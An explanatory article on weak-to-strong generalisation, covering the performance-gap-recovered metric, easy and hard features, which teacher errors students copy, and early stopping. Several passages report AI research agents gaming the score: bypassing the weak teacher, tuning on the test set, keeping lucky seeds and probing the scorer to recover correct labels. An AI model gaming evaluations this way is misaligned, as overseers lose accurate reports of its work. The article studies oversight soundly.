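# Weak-to-Strong Generalisation and the Role of Easy and Hard Features in Training Data

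## What is weak-to-strong generalisation, and what makes a feature easy or hard?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model (the strong student), trained only on the predictions of a less capable one (the weak teacher), becomes more accurate than its teacher. Some of the teacher's predictions are wrong and nobody marks which ones, yet the student correctly answers some of the questions its teacher got wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family and found the effect in almost every pairing of teacher and student they tried.

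Burns and colleagues studied this because they were worried about supervision. Developers adjust chatbots largely through human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that went with the paper, gives the example of a future model that writes millions of lines of new code, which even experts would find very hard to understand. Anyone grading that code would be a weak teacher. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they had a small model stand in for the human and a large one stand in for the superhuman system.

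Burns and colleagues point out two gaps in the analogy, both of which would make the problem look easier in the experiments than it really is. Large models learn from human-written text, so a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's mistakes. Many of the test tasks also probably appeared in some form in the large models' original training data, which would make good performance easier to draw out.

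Weak-to-strong generalisation also matters in everyday model development. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that developers increasingly use existing models to label data and then train more capable models on it.

### The three training runs

A label is the answer attached to an input, such as "positive" for a film review. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that uses labelled inputs to adjust the pretrained model for one task.

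Burns and colleagues took 22 standard language datasets and turned each into a set of yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for instance, became several pairs of question and candidate answer, each labelled correct or incorrect, so that guessing would score 50%. They split each dataset in half, keeping related items (two questions about the same passage, say) on the same side of the split. Then came three runs:

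1. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak teacher. They had it predict answers for the second half, which it had never seen, and those predictions are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned the same large pretrained model separately, with correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, and it shows roughly what the large model can do on the task when its supervision is good.

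All three models then answer the same test questions and are scored against the correct answers. The second run uses fresh inputs because a teacher can partly memorise the answers it trained on, so its predictions on its training inputs would overstate its ability.

Weak labels can be hard, giving only the teacher's choice (such as "positive"), or soft, giving the teacher's probability (such as "83% positive"). Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and hard ones for a set of chess puzzles, where the label was the single move that the teacher rated most likely. Soft labels carry more information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain why with the example of an image classifier shown a BMW. The classifier may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the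 ratio reflects which things the classifier treats as alike.

Some experiments train a linear probe instead of fine-tuning the large student model. The experimenter freezes the model, records its internal activations for each input, and fits a linear classifier to them. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning, and it roughly measures how much the frozen model already represents in an accessible form. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train both ways and got average accuracies of 72% with probes and 82% with full fine-tuning. So a linear classifier could extract much, but not all, of what the tasks required from the frozen model's activations.

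### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose a teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 72%. The student closes 12 points of the 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. Measured values cover most of that range, depending on the task and the training method.

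This number is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A teacher at 78%, a student at 79.2% and a ceiling at 80% also give 0.6, though the student gains only 1.2 points. It also doesn't account for what the large model could do without weak labels. On the chess puzzles, some students of very weak teachers beat those teachers but still did worse than the same large model without any fine-tuning.

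PGR also doesn't show where the accuracy came from. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods that would raise PGR. On mathematics problems, one of them noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model always pick the most common answer. Anthropic was right to disqualify the entry, because the score, though real, would have had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

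Finally, computing PGR requires correct labels for both the test and the ceiling. Experimenters have these labels, but people supervising a model on questions beyond their own ability would not, so they can't use PGR to monitor a deployed system.

### Why the gain is a puzzle

Training pushes the student towards the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that reproduced the teacher's prediction on every input would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, and so a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues note that plain training on unlimited weak labels should produce this perfect imitation. To outperform its teacher, the student must therefore disagree with it on some inputs and be right more often than the teacher on those inputs.

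In the invented example above, the teacher gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no test questions right and 40 wrong. The student might reach 72 by reversing 18 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. A student that reversed a quarter of the teacher's answers at random would correct 10 and spoil 15, ending up at 55, below its teacher. To beat its teacher, a student has to disagree mostly where the teacher is wrong, and nothing in the labels marks those places.

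To outperform its teacher, the student has to copy it imperfectly on new inputs, but it can still fit every label in the training set. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that matches all its weak labels exactly. With a limited number of labels, the student still can't reproduce the teacher on all the inputs it has not seen, and under some conditions the part it fails to reproduce is more error than signal.

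*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises one theoretical explanation for why the imperfection would favour the truth: the student inherits the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent, and may filter out the rest. Burns and colleagues' intuition is that a large pretrained model plausibly already represents the task reasonably well. If so, the weak labels only have to identify which of the many things the model represents is the one wanted.

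One of their experiments fits this fairly well. They fine-tuned the large model on weak labels before fitting a linear probe with correct labels, and the probe's average accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't show what property of the data makes the improvement possible. The distinction between easy and hard features addresses that question.

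### Self-training and distillation

Researchers trained models on the predictions of other models long before 2023. In self-training, a model fitted to a small labelled dataset labels a larger unlabelled one, and the next model trains on the result. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the idea to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) present a well-known later version in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. A teacher model labels clean images, a student model of equal or larger size is trained to reproduce those labels from distorted copies, and the student then becomes the teacher for another round.

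Knowledge distillation usually runs in the opposite direction, from a large model to a small one that takes less compute to run. Hinton and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels. They remark in passing that the small model typically can't match the soft labels exactly, and that it helps if it errs towards the correct answer. This is close to the puzzle above, except that they had the correct answers available to steer the small model's errors.

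The main difference from both traditions is that the weak-to-strong student has a worse teacher and no correct labels. In Xie and colleagues' method, the student trains on correct labels alongside the teacher's, and in Hinton's digit experiment, the teacher is already the better model.

### Easy and hard features

A feature, or pattern, is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. Suppose two models have to tell bad restaurant reviews from good ones. One can do little more than react to individual words, while the other can follow what a sentence implies.

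For a given pair of models, an easy feature is one that both the weak and the strong model can use, and a hard feature is one that only the strong model can use. Suppose two models classify restaurant reviews as good or bad, and only the strong one can recognise irony. In the review "Terrible food", the word "terrible" is an easy feature, because both models can tell from it that the review is bad. The review "Our soup arrived before Christmas. We had ordered it in October." is also bad, but no single word shows this. Its irony does, and that is a hard feature for this pair.

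Shin and colleagues put this in a simple mathematical form. They write each input as two blocks of numbers, x = [x_easy, x_hard], and assume that the weak model's prediction stays the same if the hard block is replaced with zeros:

f_weak([x_easy, x_hard]) = f_weak([x_easy, 0])

In the restaurant example, if a review contains both the word "terrible" and an ironic passage, deleting the passage doesn't change the word-reading model's prediction.

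Whether a feature is easy or hard depends on the pair of models being compared, not on what people find difficult. Replacing the weak model with one that handles irony makes irony an easy feature, even though the reviews stay the same. If neither model can use a feature, it is neither easy nor hard in this sense and plays no part in the comparison. Researchers usually sort models into weak and strong by size, and *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a model's size as the measure of its initial capacity, but size is only a stand-in for what a model can use. A model also may not use every feature it can. For example, a strong model that is able to pick up on irony may still rely on the word "terrible" whenever that is enough.

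Real text isn't divided into labelled blocks of easy and hard features, and a model can grasp irony to varying degrees. Shin and colleagues call their model of the data extremely simple, and it is best treated as an aid to clear thinking.

### Hard features are not hard examples

Hard examples often don't contain hard features. A hard example is, roughly, one that a model or a person is likely to get wrong. Burns and colleagues graded chess puzzles by how often human players fail them, and items in the language datasets by how large a model has to be to answer them correctly. Both grades apply to whole examples, and neither identifies the property that made an example difficult.

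The soup review is hard for the word-reading model because it lacks the easy feature, a word like "terrible". The review's irony makes no difference, since the model can't detect it. In Shin and colleagues' formal version, such an input has zeros in its easy block, and the weak model outputs a probability of exactly 0.5.

An example can also be hard for other reasons. "I would feel terrible keeping this place to myself" contains the easy feature, but here it points to the wrong label. A review that says only "We went on Tuesday" may contain nothing that either model can use to predict the label. The examples that the weak model gets wrong will include all of these kinds, so a high error rate on a set of inputs is poor evidence that they contain a hard feature.

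An easy example can also contain a hard feature, and this case matters more for weak-to-strong training. The review "Terrible service. Our soup arrived before Christmas, and we had ordered it in October." is easy for the word-reading model, which can label it correctly from the word "terrible". But the review also contains a hard feature, the implied complaint about a long wait, and the teacher's correct label applies to that too.

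## How much better than its teacher does a strong student become?

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues found that a large student typically recovered about half of the gap between teacher and ceiling on standard language tasks, but only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Experiments with newer models mostly fit this pattern. A few gave much higher scores, which need careful interpretation.

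### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. In the results that follow, the student is trained to fit the weak labels, with no special method to help it.

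Students did best on the 22 language datasets. Even when a very small teacher supervised a student with many orders of magnitude more compute, PGR stayed above 0.2, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. These are medians across datasets, and individual datasets varied a lot. PGR rose with teacher size and with student size. The rise with student size is more encouraging, because human supervisors won't improve nearly as fast as models do. Still, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 0.25.

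Chess showed the opposite trend. For any given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, and Burns and colleagues suspected from the shape of the curves that the largest students might even be losing accuracy. The models had seen many games between fairly strong players in pretraining, but solving a puzzle means finding the best move in a position, which is often not the move somebody played. Each teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for its student. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size.

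The third task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Using the data behind ChatGPT's own reward models, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 0.1 of the gap. PGR almost never rose above 0.2, even when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. This was the worst of the three results and probably the most important, since reward models are the main way human judgement shapes a chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

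They also tested how much of this requires fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, they put five labelled examples into the prompt and had the model answer new questions directly. With correct labels in the prompt, the largest models came close to their fine-tuned versions on many tasks. With weak labels in the prompt, the largest students matched or beat students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels. So the knowledge needed for many of these tasks is fairly easy to draw out of very large models. Another possible explanation is that the pretraining text already included the tasks, or something close to them.

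### A student that had never seen a label

To test that explanation, Burns and colleagues switched to image models. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the students were DINO models, which learn from images without labels or captions. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. Burns and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each DINO model's frozen activations to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested it on 10,000 other pictures.

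| Student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B/8 version | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 0.415 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 version | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 0.578 |

For the first row, the calculation is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.415, or 41.5%.

DINO was pretrained on images without category labels, and it could not be prompted to name a category. Any knowledge it had of the categories had to be latent in what it had learned from the images, and training on AlexNet's flawed labels was enough to bring some of it out.

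This is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require a student that has already seen the answers. But the experiment is small, with one teacher, two students and one task, and it can't show how much earlier exposure inflated the language results.

The ResNet-50 student, in the second row of the table, has the higher PGR but the lower accuracy. Its PGR is higher because its ceiling was only 7.1 points above the teacher, so a gain of 4.1 points recovered more than half of the gap. The other student would still be the better choice for labelling pictures, because it is more accurate.

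### Smaller steps and unlabelled text

Chess students did well with teachers near their own size and badly with much smaller ones, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, that model labels a new set for the next, and so on up to the largest. They used two intermediate models and three rounds of training, with 50,000 new puzzles in each.

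On chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With plain training, accuracy levelled off as the gap between teacher and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. That makes sense, because small steps help only if a student learns better from a teacher near its own size, and of the three tasks this held only for chess.

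For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues instead improved the student's results by giving it extra practice at predicting text before training it on weak labels. The text was the conversations and candidate answers from the reward-modelling data. They left out the human preferences, so the student saw both good and bad answers without being told which were which. They did this to make the concepts relevant to the task more prominent inside the model.

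This extra practice raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got it too. When Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, close to the results on the other tasks. However, they used correct labels to find that moment, so a supervisor with only weak labels couldn't do the same. They also warn that some of the candidate answers may have come from people or stronger models, in which case the text itself could have given the student a hint of what good answers look like.

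The largest improvement on the language tasks came from changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions. This raised the median for the widest gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Several standard methods, including stronger regularisation and training on rephrased inputs, made no significant difference.

### A replication with open models

OpenAI's models were private, so it mattered whether others could reproduce the effect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The teacher was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion.

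EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets, most of them the same as OpenAI's. On four, the teacher, student and ceiling model all scored nearly perfectly, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its teacher on the other 21.

EleutherAI did not repeat the experiment exactly. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so its PGR values aren't directly comparable with those based on accuracy. Its standard training recipe also included a version of the confidence term, so the student wasn't trained only to fit the weak labels. Neither difference seems likely to explain gains on every informative dataset.

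EleutherAI then tried to increase the gains, mostly without success:

- The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the large model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.
- Three changes to the training objective did little. The confidence term looked best, with better results than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.
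- Simple classifiers fitted to the large model's activations were meant to catch bad weak labels. Dropping the labels they disagreed with most, or replacing the weak labels with their predictions, usually gave worse students than leaving the data alone.

EleutherAI suggests from this that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That's possible, but the failure of a few methods is weak evidence for it. EleutherAI also cautions that its results may not hold for larger models, and Burns and colleagues found that the confidence term helped most when the strong model was much larger than its teacher.

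### Newer models and reward modelling

On text classification, later results look similar to the early ones. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a Qwen student with about seven billion parameters learned from a single Pythia teacher with 1.4 billion, and PGR was 0.42 or 0.51 depending on the training objective. Combining labels from five different weak teachers raised PGR to as high as 0.83. Different teachers make partly different mistakes, so combining their labels probably removed some errors before the student trained on them.

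Reward modelling is still harder, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student's success depends heavily on its pretraining. They used snapshots saved at intervals during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each on preference labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher. The early snapshots failed to beat the teacher, but later ones succeeded. Eventually further pretraining stopped helping and the results fluctuated.

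Size alone doesn't make a model a strong student. An early snapshot of Pythia-6.9B has as many parameters as the finished model, but it can't outperform a teacher a seventh of its size. Yao and colleagues also found that snapshots did better as students when a linear probe could read the relevant concepts from their activations. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out concepts the model has already learned, though the correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model.

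*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a recent project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to raise PGR. The task was to judge which of two chat answers is better, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. Their best PGR was 0.23, close to OpenAI's 2023 result on reward modelling. The AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

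The 0.97 is almost certainly too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Sometimes they trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. They also worked out that they could find a question's correct label by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose.

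A fairer test applies the methods to data that the agents hadn't used in their search. Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding score was about twice the hand-tuned baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. These results are strong for models of this size, and they give reason to doubt that plain training already brings a student to its full ability.

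One of these methods, however, did not produce a clear gain when scaled up. It estimates which weak labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences before any fine-tuning, and had scored 0.78 in the original setting. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They blame the way they extracted the preferences and suspect that a richer way of eliciting them would have worked better, but nobody has shown this yet.

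### When the student has to write

All the tasks so far have short answers, either a label or a chess move. When the student has to produce a whole solution, what the teacher provides matters a lot.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses DeepSeek models to compare training a student in mathematics on a weak teacher's step-by-step solutions with training it on final answers alone. In one comparison, students trained on worked solutions scored 75.2%, against a ceiling of 80.36%, while the student trained on final answers scored 13.64%, against a ceiling of 30.93%. Students trained on final answers did worse than their own teachers, so weak-to-strong generalisation failed in that setting. A plausible reason is that a worked solution with a wrong answer may still contain correct steps, whereas a wrong answer alone teaches the student nothing useful.

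*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a greater success. Its student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on reasoning written by a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and performed much better than that teacher. It also beat a copy of itself trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. But the teacher was weak in the sense of being small. It already had reasoning training that the student lacked, so it could pass on a way of working through problems as well as the answers. This differs considerably from Burns and colleagues' setup, where the teacher supplies only labels.

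The early figures have held up fairly well for plain training. Text classification still gives a PGR of about 0.5, and preference data gives about 0.2 even after some hand-tuning. None of the later experiments repeats the chess results, so those are harder to judge. The newer work also covers a much narrower range of model sizes than the 2023 experiments did. Apart from the brief trial on Sonnet 4, its students have at most 14 billion parameters, so it can't confirm what Burns and colleagues saw at the widest gaps.

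### When the gap is small

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used teachers of one to two billion parameters to train Llama and Qwen students of eight billion parameters as reward models. Their results include PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, or about 15.4 and −13.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

The first student's gain over its teacher was about fifteen times the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, probably because that gap was tiny. A gain of 1.23 points across a gap of 0.08 points would give a PGR of exactly 1,537.5%. With a gap that narrow, a handful of test questions can move PGR by several whole units, and a different random seed might produce a completely different number.

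The meaning of the score can even reverse when the ceiling model does worse than the teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 80% and the ceiling model, through bad luck in training, gets 79.9%. A student that falls to 78.5% then has a PGR of −1.5 / −0.1 = 15, which is very high even though the student is worse than its teacher.

Le and colleagues also report the difference in points between student and teacher, which doesn't depend on the ceiling. They measure it on both the training dataset and others, because a student can improve on its training dataset and still fail to transfer. The gains look modest. One Qwen student that trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that data and by 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% had a net transfer score of −0.39 points on Anthropic's data, so its PGR did not predict how well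 it would do on other datasets.

A student trained on weak labels sometimes outperforms the same model trained on human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on human preferences with the same models trained on preferences predicted by a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. A separate model compared their answers with those of a baseline version. The models trained on weak labels averaged 55.8% on this comparison, and those trained on human labels averaged 53.9%. Human preferences are noisy, and a small model's predictions of them may be more consistent. If training on human labels defines the ceiling, the student here exceeds it, and PGR no longer measures how much of the student's ability the teacher has drawn out.

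PGR also doesn't account for the option of training the strong model directly on the correct labels used to train the teacher, which in the standard setup cover the first half of the data. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which compares the weak-to-strong student with a strong model trained on those same labels. A ratio below 1 means that direct training would have given a more accurate model with less computation, and this can happen even when the student's PGR is high.

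## Which of the teacher's errors does the student copy?

A strong student mostly copies the mistakes that it can predict from the input. If a teacher gets every long question wrong, the student can learn to make the same mistakes, because it can detect a question's length. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the student has no pattern to learn, and over many examples the mistakes tend to cancel out. So two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students.

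### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a student treats 25 positive restaurant reviews as alike, and the teacher has a 30% chance of mislabelling each one, independently of the others. If the student is a neural network that gives similar inputs similar answers, its answer for the group will end up near the majority label. The majority is wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 labels are wrong, which has a probability of about 1.7%. Labels that are 70% accurate can therefore produce a student that is right about 98% of the time on such groups.

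Now suppose the teacher's errors follow a rule. Thirty percent of the good reviews mention a queue ("Worth the queue!"), and the teacher labels all of these bad and the other good reviews correctly. Its accuracy on good reviews is still 70%. But if the student groups 25 good reviews that mention a queue, every label is wrong, so the majority vote is wrong too, and collecting more labels won't help.

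Whether the student copies the error also depends on how it groups the reviews. If it didn't distinguish the good reviews that mention a queue from the other good reviews, the correct labels would outnumber the wrong ones, and it wouldn't copy the error.

### Teachers with designed errors

Burns and colleagues tested this by building teachers whose errors they controlled. They ran SciQ, a set of science exam questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, which are long lists of numbers. The teachers and students were linear probes on these activations. Students could use the whole list, but each teacher could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers. This made the teachers very easy to copy, since a student could match any of them exactly by ignoring the rest of the list. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000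 for the students.

The students barely improved on these teachers. They agreed with the teachers far more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights in the probe.

Next they flipped some of the correct labels at random, until the labels were exactly as accurate as those of the earlier teachers (from about 58% to about 85%). The student was now much more accurate than its labels. There were as many errors as before, and the only difference was how predictable they were.

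In a third version, which combined the two, Burns and colleagues took the teacher that used 300 numbers and randomly flipped up to 10% of its labels. The students were about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, which is perhaps the clearest result of the three.

These probes are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, so Burns and colleagues also designed errors for their ordinary language datasets. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak teacher's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

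- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where the ceiling model was least confident
- where the ceiling model was most confident and correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though each contained the same number of errors. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but they learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real weak teacher's errors. Flipping the labels of questions that a strong model answers correctly with great confidence produces the most artificial kind of error, because a weaker model can often answer those questions too. It is still useful as a worst case, because the labels contradict the student on the questions it knows best.

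In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could match the teacher's label just by reading that sentence. Mean PGR across the tasks fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 without the added sentence. The questions, the labels and the student's knowledge from pretraining were the same as before, but the student now had an easier way to fit the labels than by using that knowledge.

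This makes the earlier worry about human mistakes more serious, because a model that can predict its supervisor's answer without any such sentence may learn to report what a person would say.

### How many errors real students copy

Burns and colleagues measured copying with real teachers by counting how often the student and teacher gave the same answer on test questions. Suppose a teacher gets 60 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 76. At most 60 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so the two must share at least 16 mistakes.

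Agreement between student and teacher was high on all three tasks and at every model size. It was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so students were copying some errors even when they beat their teachers.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. That seems plausible, because a small model's mistakes come from its own shortcomings, which need not match any property that a large model detects.

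Later work with open models gives a rough idea of the proportions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairings of a teacher with one to three billion parameters and a student with seven to nine billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. On average the teachers scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which works out at a PGR of about 0.46. The test questions then fall into groups according to which models answered them correctly:

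- Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore copied a little over a quarter of the errors that the strong model was demonstrably able to avoid.
- Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. Some of it could be luck, since a second training run of the same strong model would also get some of these questions right.

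The same experiments compared the mistakes the student made before training with the teacher's. The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and it rises as their mistakes coincide more. Gains were larger on tasks where the mistakes were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gains. Much of this came from differences in the accuracy gap between teacher and student, and controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35. The remaining correlation is evidence that the kind of error matters, though no one varied the similarity directly to test its effect.

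Li and Cai study a simple mathematical model in which the student can represent only part of each teacher's error. They prove that changing the direction of the errors, while keeping their size fixed, can change which teacher is best for the student. A developer who chooses between weak teachers by accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

### Overfitting before the first pass ends

In Burns and colleagues' reward modelling experiments, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data). When the two were close in size, accuracy typically kept rising to the end. The larger student was learning what the teacher's errors had in common. It can't have been memorising individual labels through repetition, as in ordinary overfitting,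 because it had not yet seen any example twice.

Burns and colleagues measured the damage by finding, in retrospect, the point in training when the student was most accurate on correct labels. On the language tasks, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when they used the weak labels to decide when to stop. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point gained about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance.

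*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small network that shows the same rise and fall. The paper's artificial data contains easy and hard features, called signals. In its simulation, 30% of the examples contain only hard signals. The teacher can only guess on these and gets half wrong, so it should be about 85% accurate overall, and it scored 85.1%.

With 20,000 weak labels, the student became almost perfectly accurate on new examples early in training. At that point it matched only about 85% of those labels, because it predicted the true answer even for examples the teacher had mislabelled. With further training, it matched more of the weak labels and became less accurate on new examples.

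Oh and colleagues attribute the fall to how training weighs examples. With the loss they use, a label's influence on the student equals one minus the probability the student gives that label. Suppose the student is 95% sure of the true answer to each of several similar examples. Each correct label then has an influence of 0.05 and each wrong label 0.95, so one wrong label has as much influence as 19 correct ones. As the student improves, the wrong labels come to dominate its training. They prove that the early success occurs, but support the later decline only with simulations and this intuition.

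Stopping early mattered less when data was scarcer. With 2,000 labels, the student still outperformed its teacher after long training, while with 75 labels it fitted every label and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern on images of handwritten digits they had altered to create easy and hard signals. The student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Each figure averages five runs, which varied by up to four points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

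Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that more weak labels can hurt the student in linear regression too, even when teacher and student are equally capable and the student trains to completion. The student needs enough labels to learn the signal, but with too many it copies the teacher's noise. They cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the student's gain towards zero. This fits the earlier point that a student with unlimited weak labels should become a perfect copy of its teacher.

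The best time to stop training also depends on what the student has to learn. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study networks in which only the last layer is trained. They find that the stopping time and the target function together determine whether the student improves on its teacher greatly, modestly or not at all.

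Stopping early may not help when errors are random. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) examines networks trained on data where a considerable fraction of the labels is impossible to predict. In the larger, deeper image networks, accuracy showed essentially no decline late in training, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. This agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw when they flipped labels at random. Theoretical work on shallow networks, however, has found that accuracy eventually falls as the network fits random errors. Oh and colleagues studied a network with only two layers, so the decline they saw may partly reflect its size. For large models, the main danger is probably errors that the student can learn to predict.

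### Removing suspect labels

Removing a weak teacher's doubtful labels before training could keep the student from copying its errors, but it also removes the hard questions, because the teacher tends to be least reliable on those.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* shows both effects in mathematics. The teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered each question ten times, and the student trained only on questions where the teacher gave the same answer often enough. On grade-school problems, this filtering raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter student from 75.20% to 80.28%. PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99, which makes the gain look larger than it is, because only about 5.6 points separated the teacher from the ceiling.

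Stricter filtering eventually made students worse. On a harder set of problems, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, it lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66. It also reduced the share of questions on counting and probability from 10.79% to 4.31%.

The researchers therefore had the trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the enlarged set. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose to 81.50%, a gain of about 16 questions on a test of 1,319. A gain that small could be chance, but the other three combinations of model and dataset also improved.

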